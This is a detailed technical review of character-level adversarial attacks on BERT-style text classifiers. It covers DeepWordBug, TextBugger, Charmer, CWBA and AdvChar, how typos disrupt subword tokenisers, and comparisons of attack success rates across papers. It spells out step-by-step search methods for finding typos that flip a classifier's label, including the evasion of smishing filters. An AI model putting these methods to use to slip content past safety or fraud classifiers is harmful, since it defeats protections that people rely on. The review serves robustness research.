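Choosing the typo at random makes sense against a classifier with a fixed word list, because the classifier treats every misspelling as the same unknown word. There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, and a typical list has at most 50,000 words, so a random typo rarely produces another listed word. In Gao and colleagues' test on AG News, three of the four kinds of typo worked about equally well. Swaps did worse because each one counted as two edits toward the limit.

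The maximum edit distance was 30, which is generous for news items averaging 41 words. By replacing one letter per word, the attack could misspell nearly three-quarters of an average item. With the combined score, it reduced the recurrent network's accuracy from 90.5% to 24.8%, but a reader would notice the edits.

The reasoning behind random typos does not apply to BERT, because its tokeniser can usually split a misspelt word into known subwords. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran DeepWordBug against BERT in 2024, none of its altered texts contained an unknown token. Different typos in the same word can therefore give BERT different inputs, and an attacker can gain by comparing the typos.

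### TextBugger: try five edits and keep the best

TextBugger does compare edits, though only five per word. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, call them "bugs":

- Insert a space into a word of fewer than six letters. Splitting longer words might produce two real words, though the paper's own examples include "f oolish" and "awfull y".
- Delete a random letter other than the first or last.
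- Swap two neighbouring letters, again leaving the first and last alone, in words of more than four letters.
- Replace a character with a look-alike, such as "0" for "o" or "@" for "a", or with its neighbour on the keyboard, such as "n" for "m".
- Replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a word-vector space.

TextBugger also replaces whole words with their neighbours in GloVe, which makes it a mixed attack rather than a purely character-level one. Li, Ji and colleagues wanted to avoid vectors that place "worst" near "better", and chose GloVe because they expected its neighbours to have similar meanings. But GloVe also places opposites together, such as "west" and "east".

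For each word in its ranking, TextBugger runs the classifier on all five versions and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's confidence most. It then compares the new text with the original and ends the attack unsuccessfully if the similarity score is 0.8 or lower. Otherwise, it stops if the label has changed or moves on to the next word if it hasn't. Unlike TextFooler, it always measures similarity against the original text, so the score reflects all the edits made so far. It doesn't try a milder edit when the most damaging one fails the similarity check.

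The white-box and black-box forms differ only in how they rank words. The white-box form uses the derivative of the correct label's confidence with respect to each word. The black-box form first classifies each sentence separately, discards those whose label differs from that of the full text, and sorts the rest by confidence. It then ranks the words in the top sentence by deleting them one at a time, and edits them before moving on to the next sentence.

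Ranking sentences before words saves queries on long texts. In a hypothetical review of ten sentences with 20 words each, deleting every word one at a time would take 200 queries. TextBugger needs ten to rank the sentences and about 20 more to rank the words in the top-ranked sentence. If editing that sentence changes the label, it doesn't have to rank the other 180 words.

Li, Ji and colleagues used TextBugger to attack nine online sentiment services and fastText, a simple classifier from Facebook. Against Google's service, TextBugger misspelt or replaced 1.9% of the words in IMDB reviews and succeeded on 70.1% of the reviews, whereas DeepWordBug changed a fixed 10% of the words and succeeded on 43.6%. They attribute TextBugger's changing fewer words to its choosing the best edit instead of a random one. This is probably part of the explanation, but TextBugger also starts with the most important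 sentences, can replace whole words, and stops when it succeeds.

### Trying every permitted typo

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, try every permitted typo in every permitted word, without ranking them, until one changes the label. To keep the text readable, they allow only swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard-neighbour replacements inside a word. They leave the first and last letters unchanged because psychological studies had found that people can read words with jumbled inner letters. They also exclude stop words and words of fewer than four letters.

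Even so, an eight-letter word has about 220 possible typos: six deletions, five swaps, 182 insertions (26 letters in each of seven gaps) and perhaps 30 keyboard replacements. A sentence with eight such words has nearly 1,800.

If the attack needs two typos, it keeps the single edit that left the least confidence in the correct label and then tries every permitted edit in the remaining words. For the same sentence, this takes about 3,300 runs of the classifier, while trying every pair would take about 1.4 million. However, the search can miss a pair that works only in combination. So although a failed search for one typo proves that no single permitted typo works, a failed search for two does not rule out a working pair.

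In the 2019 tests on short film reviews, one typo reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the attacker could only swap letters, accuracy fell to 64.1%, so having a choice of edit types matters much more here than it did for DeepWordBug. Pruthi and colleagues explain that a model with a fixed word list receives the same unknown token for most typos, while a model that reads subwords or characters receives a different input for each.

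Trying every candidate typo becomes slow on longer texts. In the 2024 tests on BERT, this attack averaged 49.5 seconds per AG News item.

### Charmer: test the positions before trying the characters

Charmer also compares individual typos, but only at the most promising positions. DeepWordBug and TextBugger choose a word first, then a character within it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that a word's importance may be a poor guide to which of its characters to change. An earlier attack by Yang and colleagues (2020) ranked characters by masking them one at a time, but it could not insert new ones.

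Charmer can consider insertions, deletions and replacements together because it treats the gaps between characters as editable positions. It puts a placeholder in each gap and at both ends of the text, so "film" becomes "·f·i·l·m·", with nine positions. Replacing a placeholder with a character inserts that character, as in "fialm". Replacing a character with a placeholder deletes it, as in "flm", and replacing one character with another gives "felm". Charmer then removes the remaining placeholders to produce ordinary text.

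A text of L characters has L + 1 gaps, counting the ends, and therefore 2L + 1 positions. At each position, the attack can put any character of the alphabet or the placeholder. For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 60, this gives

(2 × 100 + 1) × (60 + 1) = 201 × 61 = 12,261

possible single edits. This is an upper limit, since 201 of them put back what was already there and another 100 are duplicate insertions. For example, adding another "m" just before or just after the "m" in "film" gives "filmm" either way. At most 11,960 different texts remain.

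Charmer rates each text by the loss

L = max_{k≠y} f_k − f_y,

where f_y is the score of the correct label and f_k the score of another label. This is GBDA's margin with the sign reversed, so it turns positive once a wrong label leads. It has no cut-off, so it can still rank several edits that all change the label.

To make one edit in the 100-character text, Charmer goes through these steps:

1. It puts a space in each of the 201 positions in turn and calculates the loss. If a position already contains a space, it removes the space instead.
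2. It keeps the 20 positions with the highest loss.
3. It tries all 61 choices at each of these positions, for 20 × 61 = 1,220 altered texts.
4. It keeps the text with the highest loss.

The whole round takes 201 + 1,220 = 1,421 evaluations, about a ninth as many as trying every possible edit. If the label has changed, the attack stops. Otherwise it repeats all four steps on the altered text, up to 10 edits in most of the 2024 tests and 20 on AG News.

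The attack uses the space only as a test character, and the final edit is often different. Against BERT, the most common edits inserted punctuation marks and symbols such as brackets, question marks and dollar signs. The attack uses only characters that occur in the collection under attack.

Charmer may miss useful positions because it uses a space as its test character. BERT's tokeniser ignores repeated spaces, so adding one at the start or end of a word has no effect on the classifier, even if a letter or symbol in the same place would.

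Charmer also drops Pruthi and colleagues' restrictions on which letters it may change, and it can edit the same word twice. This freedom matters little against an ordinary BERT classifier. When Charmer had to leave first and last letters, short words and already edited words alone and use only lowercase letters, its success rate on SST-2 fell from 100% to 96.7%, and its average number of edits rose from 1.5 to 1.9. The restrictions make a much larger difference when a spelling corrector protects the classifier.

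### How many positions are enough?

Keeping 20 positions is a compromise between finding the best edit and saving time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested nine settings, from one to 70 positions, on BERT, using the SST-2 film reviews and allowing one edit per text. They also searched all positions to find the highest success rate a single edit could reach, and tested a version that picked positions at random. The average review had 214 positions and the longest had 489.

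The success rate rose with every increase in the number of positions, but beyond 20 the gains were too small to justify the extra time. The table shows how the time grows for the 100-character text.

| Positions kept | Evaluations to rank positions | Evaluations to try characters | Total for one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 61 | 262 |
| 5 | 201 | 305 | 506 |
| 10 | 201 | 610 | 811 |
| 20 | 201 | 1,220 | 1,421 |
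| 70 | 201 | 4,270 | 4,471 |
| All 201 | – | 12,261 | 12,261 |

Ranking the positions gave a much higher success rate than choosing them at random, whatever number of positions was tested, and added only about 0.25 seconds per review. The space test is therefore a useful guide despite its drawback. But the comparison covers only short reviews and first edits. In longer texts, 20 positions are a smaller share of the total, so the best number may differ.

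The fast version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only the top position. On AG News it took 3.1 seconds per text, compared with 8.7 for the full version, and averaged 4.9 edits instead of 3.7. On RTE it averaged fewer edits than the full version (1.4 against 1.6) only because it failed on the harder texts, which need more edits.

Llama 2 is much slower to run, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the fast version of Charmer and narrowed the search further. They masked each token to find the most important ones, then tested only the positions inside those tokens. The attack therefore again picks a larger unit before a character, as DeepWordBug and TextBugger do, but Charmer still tests positions within that unit.

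### Why rank the positions again after each edit?

DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank words once, before making any edits. Charmer calculates a new ranking in every round, because one typo can change how much the others matter.

In the line "a superb, wonderful film", misspelling "superb" might raise the loss by only 0.2 at first, but by 1.5 once "wonderful" is misspelt (the numbers are invented). Ranking the words again then puts "superb" first.

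A typo can also change how much each position in the same word matters. If the first typo has already broken the subword that supported the correct label, a second typo there may have no further effect. The first typo can also create new subwords, and breaking one of those may strengthen the attack or undo the first typo's effect.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give this reason for repeating the ranking, but they do not report a version of Charmer with a fixed order, so the benefit for character edits is uncertain. In Yoo and colleagues' tests with words, updating the order reduced the number of edits but raised the success rate only slightly on average. Re-ranking accounts for only 201 of the 1,421 evaluations in a round of Charmer, or 14%, but for 77% in the fast version.

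### Preset typos and guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work measures the effect of preset typos instead of searching for the worst one. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) applies deletions, replacements, swaps and insertions to a fixed share of the words. It argues that earlier work, including Charmer, focused on designing attacks and left open how different kinds of typo affect a model. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses preset edits to study how a DistilBERT classifier's confidence changes.

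*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) compares filters for fraudulent text messages at several levels of character obfuscation. Disguised characters made the classical models fail almost completely but did far less harm to mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two multilingual transformers. Changes to a message's structure harmed both transformers more than disguised characters did.

Results like these indicate how well a classifier handles noise, but not how well it would withstand Charmer. Suppose that 120 of the 12,000 possible edits to a text would change its label. A typo picked at random would then work 1% of the time, while a search through all 12,000 edits would always succeed.

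A search can also find edits that change the text's meaning, because one changed character can turn a word into another. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adopts extra rules on character edits to help preserve the meaning, though it attacks the text encoder of CLIP (a model that matches images with text) rather than a classifier.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) aims to prove that a classifier still chooses the correct label for every text within edit distance k of the original. Such a proof would rule out any successful attack within that distance. A failed Charmer attack proves much less, because Charmer leaves most of the possible edits untried even when it makes only one edit to the 100-character text. With two edits, there are about 150 million possible sequences.

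## Why does one typo disturb a subword model, and how do subword attacks use this?

BERT's tokeniser keeps "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "##sf" and "##on". The vector for "boston" reflects the many sentences about the city in BERT's pretraining data, while the vectors for the three pieces reflect the unrelated words that contain those pieces. The classifier receives only the vectors, not the letters, so nothing in its input directly shows that the three pieces differ from "boston" by one character.

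The edit distance between the two spellings is 1 in characters but 3 in subwords, because "bo" replaces "boston" and two more pieces follow it. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that this is typical of five families of tokenisers. Replacing one random character changed 2.7 to 3.7 subwords on average, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

They also report that character noise disturbs the sequence of subwords four to ten times as much as deleting words does, but they compare the two at equal noise rates. If 10% of characters are wrong and words have five letters, about 41% of words contain a typo, whereas deleting 10% of words leaves the other 90% intact. A single typo therefore has a smaller effect than that ratio suggests.

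Some typos do not break a word up. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tokeniser built from web text may have a subword for "teh", because people often mistype "the". A model that has seen "teh" thousands of times can learn what it means, but it has probably never seen "bosfon".

### Is the number of pieces to blame, or their vectors?

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares two small language models that use the same tokeniser, so a typo produces the same pieces in both. One has ordinary vectors, while the other builds each vector from the bytes of the piece, which gives similar spellings similar vectors. Over 110 pairs of prompts, typos disturbed the byte-based model's predictions less on every overall measure. Splitting a word seems to do less harm when the pieces' vectors still reflect its spelling. The test covered next-word prediction by a model with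 124 million parameters, so the effect on a classifier could be larger or smaller.

Tao and colleagues found another reason to doubt that the number of subwords alone explains the damage. When a typo and a word edit changed the same number of subwords, the word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far. A typo can do a lot of damage because it changes several subwords at once, even though each change matters less than losing a word.

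Many typos don't change the label. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 language model, on instructions and had it sort AG News items by topic. Its accuracy was 67% on clean text and stayed there when random characters replaced 10% of the originals, but fell to 46% at 30%. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found that typos in informative words did the most damage to BERT, so an attack has to break up the words the classifier relies on.

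### Why a letter has no gradient

The gradient runs backwards from the loss through the network's layers and stops at the subword vectors. The tokeniser comes before these vectors and matches strings against a list, an operation that has no gradient. Changing "t" to "f" in "boston" replaces one vector with three others rather than shifting it slightly. HotFlip can therefore rate only subword swaps on BERT.

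An attacker with access to the model can use its internals to choose which word to alter, then try ordinary typos in it. In *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022) ranked words by attention, a measure of how much weight the model's layers give to each word, and then applied the kinds of typo that Pruthi and colleagues used. The attack succeeded on 73.1% of texts in one collection and 93.5% in another, compared with 4.0% and 49.8% for a word-level attack that used the same ranking.

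That comparison favours the typos because the word-level attack had to keep the similarity score above 0.936 and could only replace a word with one of the same part of speech. Khan and colleagues describe no such limits for the character attack, which misspelt about half the words in one of their example sentences.

### Chinese BERT: one character, one token

In Chinese BERT, a character is usually a token with its own vector, so gradients apply to characters directly. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, used this in an attack called AdvChar. It adds a small shift e* to the vectors of the text, replaces each shifted vector with the nearest real character to get a new text x′, and adjusts the shift to minimise

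‖e*‖ + c · g(x′).

The first term keeps the shift small, so most characters stay unchanged. The second term, weighted by c, is a margin loss on the altered text. AdvChar switches to real characters at every step, so it always computes the loss on real text.

On news headlines with 14 possible topics, AdvChar reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.8% to 0% by changing an average of 1.6 characters. On descriptions of financial accounts, which average 94 characters, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 0% with an average of 2.6 changes. Replacing two characters at random succeeded on only 4.0% of the headlines, and replacing three succeeded on only 0.6% of the descriptions. The altered texts also reduced the accuracy of other BERT classifiers to 57% and 55%.

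A Chinese character often carries the meaning of a whole word, so these edits differ from English typos. One headline reports that five youths robbed a shop and killed its female owner. AdvChar replaced the character for "female" with the surname Yu, and the label changed from society news to entertainment. Wang and colleagues explain that Yu is the name of a celebrity and occurred only in entertainment news in the training data. The classifier recognised the character but gave it too much weight, so having a token for every character does not by itself make a classifier robust.

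### CWBA: replacing the middle of a word

CWBA, the 2022 attack by Liu and colleagues, uses subword gradients to make typos in English. Their example splits "dallas" into "da", "##ll" and "##as". Replacing "##ll" with "##11" gives "da11as", which looks like a character edit but is a subword substitution. Using "##l" instead would delete a letter, and "##il" would replace one.

The attack first ranks the words by gradient. Most of the top words will be single subwords with no middle to replace, so CWBA splits them into at least three pieces by its own rule:

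1. It takes the longest subword it can find in the first half of the word as the first piece.
2. It takes the longest subword it can find in the second half as the last piece.
3. It lets the ordinary tokeniser split whatever remains in the middle.

Only the middle pieces of a word change. In one of the paper's examples, BERT correctly labelled an AG News item about pessimistic money managers as business. It contains the word "economy", which these rules could split into "econ", "##o" and "##my" (an illustrative split). Replacing "##o" with "##0" gives "econ0my", and the label changed to science and technology with this edit. Liu and colleagues count two edited words in this item. The other appears to be "cnn", which they give as an example of a look-alike change.

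To find the replacements, CWBA turns each middle piece into a Gumbel-softmax blend of all the subwords in the vocabulary, as GBDA does for whole texts. It then minimises

L = ℓ(blend) + ℓ(top subword) + 0.1 · ℓ_vis + 2 · ℓ_len.

The first two terms are margin losses. One uses the blend, which lets the attack explore many subwords at once. The other uses only the subword with the largest weight, because a blend can fool the classifier even when no single subword in it would.

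The other two terms keep the typo small. For the visual penalty ℓ_vis, Liu and colleagues rendered every subword in Helvetica and used ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to turn the images into vectors. The penalty is the distance between the original piece's vector and the weighted average for the blend, so replacing "##ll" with "##11" adds little visual penalty. The length penalty ℓ_len compares the original piece's length with the blend's average length in the same way.

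The penalty can be zero even when no subword in the blend has the right length, because it depends on the blend's average length. For example, if the original subword has two letters and the blend is half a one-letter subword and half a three-letter subword, the average length is two and the penalty is zero. The penalty becomes reliable only once most of the weight is on one subword.

### What the penalties cost and what they save

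The table shows the ablation on AG News, with BERT as the target. BERT's accuracy before the attack was 95.1%.

| Version of CWBA | After-attack accuracy | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.2% | 17.3 |
| No visual penalty | 2.7% | 25.6 |
| No length penalty | 3.0% | 26.7 |
| Neither penalty | 2.4% | 37.8 |

Without the penalties, CWBA fools BERT on a few more texts but makes more than twice as many character edits. Removing either penalty adds eight or nine edits, and removing both adds about twenty, so keeping both is worthwhile for an attacker who wants readable text. The choice of words affects the success rate far more than either penalty does.

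Even with both penalties, 17.3 edits is a lot for a news item of about 43 words, and the typical result is more heavily altered than "econ0my" suggests. In a heavier example, a Yelp review, CWBA changed "rock" to "robk", "rings" to "riigs", "baby" to "bacy" and "stating" to "staging", and the label went from positive to negative. All four edits preserve word length, but the last produces a different English word, which neither penalty is designed to prevent.

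The attack also works on models with other tokenisers. In the 2022 tests on AG News, it reduced accuracy from 94% or 95% to 2.8% for ALBERT, 4.6% for XLNet and 7.5% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa also required the most edits per text (20.1) and ALBERT the fewest (14.5).

### When the tokeniser splits the edited word again

CWBA chooses its pieces one by one, but the classifier's tokeniser receives ordinary text and splits it from scratch. The resulting pieces may differ from those the attack optimised. Liu and colleagues give the example of "bo", "##sl" and "##on", which spell "boslon". The tokeniser splits this into "bos" and "##lon", neither of which the attack chose.

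This is why the splitting rule makes the outer pieces as long as possible. A long piece is much less likely than a short one to join with a neighbouring letter to form another subword, because the vocabulary contains few long strings. The table gives Liu and colleagues' counts of BERT's attachable subwords, which are marked with hash signs. The shares are calculated from these counts because the paper's ratios for four and five letters are wrong by about a factor of ten.

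| Letters | Possible strings | In the vocabulary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| 2 | 676 | 438 | 65% |
| 3 | 17,576 | 1,438 | 8% |
| 4 | 456,976 | 1,573 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 11,881,376 | 695 | 0.006% |

The rule doesn't prevent the problem, since the tokeniser still split 31.2% of the edited words differently from the attack. Liu and colleagues attribute only 3% attack failures to this. They also say that inconsistent splitting causes 35% of failures and poor optimisation causes 65%, which at first seems to contradict the 3%.

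The figures are compatible if 3% is the failure rate among the words with a different split. Those failures would then make up about 0.9% of all edited words (0.312 × 0.03). CWBA fails on 3.4% of the AG News items that BERT classified correctly before the attack, so different splits would account for a little over a quarter of the failures, not far from 35%. This check is rough because it compares a share of words with a share of whole texts.

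The low failure rate suggests that the exact replacement pieces often don't matter much. A different split still removes the subword the classifier relied on, and that may be enough to change the label. However, CWBA can also try again with more words when an attempt fails, so a different split could make individual attempts fail more often than the overall rate shows.

The vocabulary also limits which typos CWBA can make. A one-letter piece in the middle of a word can become any other letter, but a single swap can turn a three-letter piece into only 8% of the possible three-letter strings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's effectiveness depends on vocabulary size. A score-based attack such as Charmer doesn't have this limit because it edits the text itself. It also tests the finished text, so its results already account for any change in how the tokenizer splits the edited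 words.

### Do models that read characters or bytes suffer less?

If splitting words causes much of the damage, a model with a token for every character or byte should cope better with typos. Most comparisons support this, although nearly all of them use random typos rather than typos chosen by an attack.

In the most recent comparison, from August 2026, Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, which reads characters, and the subword models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of the characters replaced at random, CANINE lost 30% of its clean-text score, while the subword models lost 45% to 51%. When the noise removed words instead, all four lost 10% to 15%. CANINE's advantage is thus specific to character noise, as the splitting explanation predicts.

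*KOMBO* (April 2026) finds a similar pattern in classifying how two Korean sentences are logically related. As the typo rate rose from 0% to 40%, subword models lost accuracy quickly, while models that read characters or parts of characters lost it gradually.

Two other papers compare byte-level language models with versions of Llama 3.2, which uses subwords. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a byte-level model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% on text in capital letters, compared with 29.6% for Llama. The byte-level models were also better on ordinary text, so robustness may not explain the whole gap. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) tests whether training on altered text can close the gap. The models had to choose the right ending for a short passage with spaces between all the letters. After ten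 rounds of this training, the subword model was still at 46.6%, while the byte-level version had improved from 48.8% to 56.1%.

A subword model may still learn to handle unusual pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned language models can cope with correctly spelt text split into single characters, but that the same models can't do so before instruction tuning.

Altıntaş and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture and data mix, changing only the tokeniser, and tested them on multiple-choice questions altered by hand. The table shows how much of its accuracy each model lost compared with the original English questions.

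| Tokeniser | Spelling and grammar errors | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% |
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% |
| mBERT | 11% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% |

The noise column covers typos, missing characters and spaces, look-alike characters and scanning errors. ByT5's tokeniser was the best of the 14 on spelling and grammar but close to average on noise. TokenMonster, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, did better on noise. Altıntaş and colleagues think this is because TokenMonster limits the ways the same word can be split. For instance, many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, but TokenMonster treats them alike. Consistent input may therefore matter as much as small units. The benchmark has only 40 basic questions in each language, so small differences in scores are weak evidence.

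In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a small encoder that turns the characters of each word into a vector, and compared it with subword tokenisers in otherwise identical classifiers. They report that the encoder made the classifiers over 10% less susceptible to character-level attacks, and up to 15% more resilient when a fifth of the words contained random typos. But they had trained the encoder to give a word and its misspellings similar vectors, so that training, and not just reading characters, may explain the improvement.

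Two models from 2020 add character information to BERT. *CharBERT* keeps the subwords and uses character information alongside them. Adversarial misspellings reduced BERT's results by more than 30%, and CharBERT's fell the least of the models tested. *CharacterBERT* replaces the subwords with word vectors built from characters. On pairs of medical sentences, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was less than one point higher than BERT's on clean text and about five points higher when 40% of the words in the test set had a typo.

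Reading text as bytes also produces much longer token sequences. In the TokSuite training runs, 100 billion tokens covered about 471 gigabytes of text with Gemma 2's tokeniser but only about 100 gigabytes with ByT5's byte-level tokeniser, which therefore needs nearly five times as many tokens for the same text.

None of the tests from 2025 and 2026 applies a search such as Charmer's to a character- or byte-level classifier. These classifiers also have their own weakness, because a character with its own vector also has a gradient. A white-box attacker can therefore use HotFlip to rate typos directly, without going through subwords as CWBA does.

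## Which attacks succeed most often when they are tested alike?

Published success rates come from different classifiers, samples and settings, so they can't be ranked directly. The closest thing to a common test is from 2024, when Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with nine earlier attacks on the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that come with TextAttack.

The tests used at most 1,000 texts from each of AG News, SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and RTE, including 872 from SST-2 and 277 from RTE. MNLI, QNLI and RTE contain pairs of texts, and the attacks could edit only the second text in each pair. The nine earlier attacks ran with their default settings.

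### The ranking on BERT

The last column averages the success rates on all five collections. It is blank for CWBA, which was tested only on AG News and SST-2.

| Attack | AG News: success | AG News: edit distance | AG News: similarity | SST-2: success | SST-2: edit distance | SST-2: similarity | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE (replacement only) | 17.1% | 15.1 | 0.97 | 66.4% | 10.1 | 0.83 | 51.6% |
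| BERT-Attack | 29.9% | 20.7 | 0.93 | 69.6% | 12.2 | 0.87 | 66.0% |
| GBDA | 42.1% | 17.8 | 0.93 | 83.4% | 12.2 | 0.85 | 69.4% |
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 0.90 | 68.5% | 6.0 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.78 | 81.4% | 3.7 | 0.80 | 72.8% |
| TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.82 | 85.3% |
| TextGrad | 85.9% | 55.4 | 0.77 | 94.0% | 21.6 | 0.75 | 86.5% |
| CWBA | 86.7% | 15.7 | 0.65 | 72.9% | 8.6 | 0.53 | – |
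| Pruthi and colleagues' search | 90.0% | 6.3 | 0.86 | 90.9% | 2.2 | 0.85 | 63.7% |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.9% | 4.9 | 0.92 | 100% | 1.7 | 0.89 | 96.0% |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 100% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 98.6% |

Charmer's success rate was at least as high as any other attack's on all five datasets, whether the target was BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT. Among the word-level attacks, TextGrad and TextFooler had nearly equal success rates, well above the rest, although TextGrad uses gradients and TextFooler uses only the model's output scores. TextGrad did better on three datasets and TextFooler on two.

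The middle of the ranking depends heavily on the dataset. GBDA succeeded on 98.0% of MNLI texts but 47.2% of QNLI texts. The typo search by Pruthi and colleagues fell further, from 90.0% on AG News to 17.7% on QNLI. It averaged 6.3 edits on AG News but 1.6 on QNLI, so it probably had a much lower limit on the number of typos on QNLI.

Small differences in success rate between attacks mean little. BERT classified only about 200 RTE texts correctly before the attacks, so each text changes the success rate by about half a percentage point. GBDA also draws its texts at random, and the paper reports two success rates for it on AG News, 42.1% in the main comparison and 46.7% in an appendix.

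### How fair was the test?

The people who ran this comparison also developed the winning attack, Charmer. They chose how many positions it keeps by testing it on SST-2 with the same BERT classifier, and the other attacks had no such tuning. But the tuning can't explain much of Charmer's lead, because Charmer-Fast keeps only one position and still beat all nine earlier attacks on every collection, with both BERT and RoBERTa.

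A more serious problem is that the attacks had different constraints. Charmer limits the number of edits but sets no minimum similarity score. TextAttack's version of BAE requires a score above about 0.94. That minimum would have ruled out many of the texts that TextGrad and CWBA produced, and some of Charmer's, since Charmer's scores averaged 0.95 on AG News and 0.90 on SST-2. The test therefore compares complete attacks as their developers or TextAttack supply them, and doesn't show which would find the most adversarial examples under a common limit.

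BAE's results suggest how much such a limit matters. BAE succeeded on 66.4% of SST-2 texts, with an average similarity of 0.83. That is well below the supposed minimum, so the limit apparently didn't apply to many of these short texts. On the longer AG News texts, BAE succeeded on 17.1%, and its average similarity of 0.97 is consistent with the limit. The two rates are hard to compare because the limit seems to have applied to one task and not the other, and the tasks differ in other ways too.

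Abad Rocamora and colleagues also checked whether attacks relied on characters missing from BERT's vocabulary, which can turn a whole word into the unknown token. This happened in 47.6% of the AG News texts that TextBugger altered and 10.8% of the QNLI texts that Charmer altered, but with no other attack. Charmer's success rate on QNLI stayed at 97.7% when the researchers removed those characters from its alphabet.

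### Why do published rates disagree?

BERT-Attack's 29.9% success rate on AG News is hard to reconcile with its original results. In 2020, Li and colleagues used it to reduce BERT's accuracy on the same dataset from 94.2% to 10.6%, a success rate of 88.7%. Other attacks show similar gaps. All the rates in the table are for BERT on AG News, and some were calculated from accuracies.

| Test | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | GBDA |
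|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | 86.7% | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | – | 88.7% | – | – |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 56.1% | 63.4% | – | – |
| Guo and colleagues, 2021 | – | – | 86.3% | 97.4% |
| Hauser and colleagues, 2021 | 85% | 79.4% | 14.3% | – |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 2024 | 79.0% | 29.9% | 17.1% | 42.1% |
| Singh and colleagues, 2026 | – | – | 14.2% | – |

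Three groups tested BAE under a strict similarity limit in 2021, 2024 and 2026, and their results lie within three percentage points of one another. Guo and colleagues' result of 86.3% is an outlier. They report an average similarity of 0.75 for BAE on AG News, which is below both TextAttack's limit and the 0.8 that BAE's developers required. They must have used a looser limit, unless they calculated similarity differently.

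For GBDA, the difference probably comes from the weights in its loss. Guo and colleagues chose the similarity weight from a range of 20 to 200 and the margin κ from 3, 5 and 10, using held-out texts. The 2024 test used default values. Its successful texts had an average similarity of 0.93, up from 0.82 in the original test, calculated the same way in both papers. A heavier similarity penalty would produce both closer texts and fewer successes.

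The original settings were effective even without access to the target's gradients. In another test, Guo and colleagues optimised GBDA's texts against GPT-2 and submitted up to 1,000 variants of each to BERT. This reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries. These figures give a success rate of 90.7%, more than twice the rate in the 2024 test, where the attack had full access to BERT.

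BERT-Attack's result is harder to explain. TextAttack's version accepts similarity scores as low as 0.2, so the similarity limit can't have blocked many edits. The number of candidate replacements for each word is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues found that BERT-Attack succeeded more often when it had more candidates to choose from, and Hauser and colleagues got a success rate of 79.4% with 48 per word. Using fewer candidates in 2024 would have reduced both the success rate and the computation needed for rare words.

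But Abad Rocamora and colleagues report only that they used default settings, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The size of the edits suggests that their version of BERT-Attack was more restricted. Li and colleagues' version changed 15.4% of the words in texts averaging 43 words, or six to seven words per text. In the 2024 test, BERT-Attack's successful texts differed from the originals by an average of 20.7 characters, or roughly three or four words.

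TextFooler's success rates agree fairly well across tests, except in the 2020 test by Li, Zhang and colleagues, who applied their own similarity check and used only texts of up to 100 words. Its similarity scores don't agree. The average on AG News was 0.57 in 2019, when the attack changed about nine words per item, and 0.84 in 2024, when the edit distance was 53, which also amounts to about nine words. The two papers probably calculated the score differently, so it isn't safe to compare similarity scores across papers even when both used the Universal Sentence Encoder.

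### The same measurements in several papers

Some results that look like independent confirmation were probably copied from an earlier paper. Guo and colleagues write that they tested the earlier attacks on TextAttack's BERT classifiers. But for AG News, Yelp, IMDB and both MNLI test sets, the after-attack accuracies, query counts and similarity scores they give for BERT-Attack are identical to those in Li and colleagues' paper. The figures for TextFooler are also identical, except that the after-attack accuracy on AG News is 12.6% instead of 12.5%.

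The two papers must have tested different classifiers, because the accuracy before the attack differs on all five test sets. On Yelp, for example, it was 95.6% in Li and colleagues' test and 97.3% in Guo and colleagues'. Two separate runs on different classifiers are unlikely to both need exactly 273 queries per review and leave exactly 5.1% accuracy.

The 2022 CWBA paper, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, also repeats the figures. Its nine accuracies and nine query counts for BERT-Attack, BAE and TextFooler on AG News, Yelp and IMDB all match those in the GBDA paper, including the 12.6%. TextFooler's 357 queries per AG News item date back to Jin and colleagues' 2019 test, so one measurement seems to appear in four papers, each from a different year.

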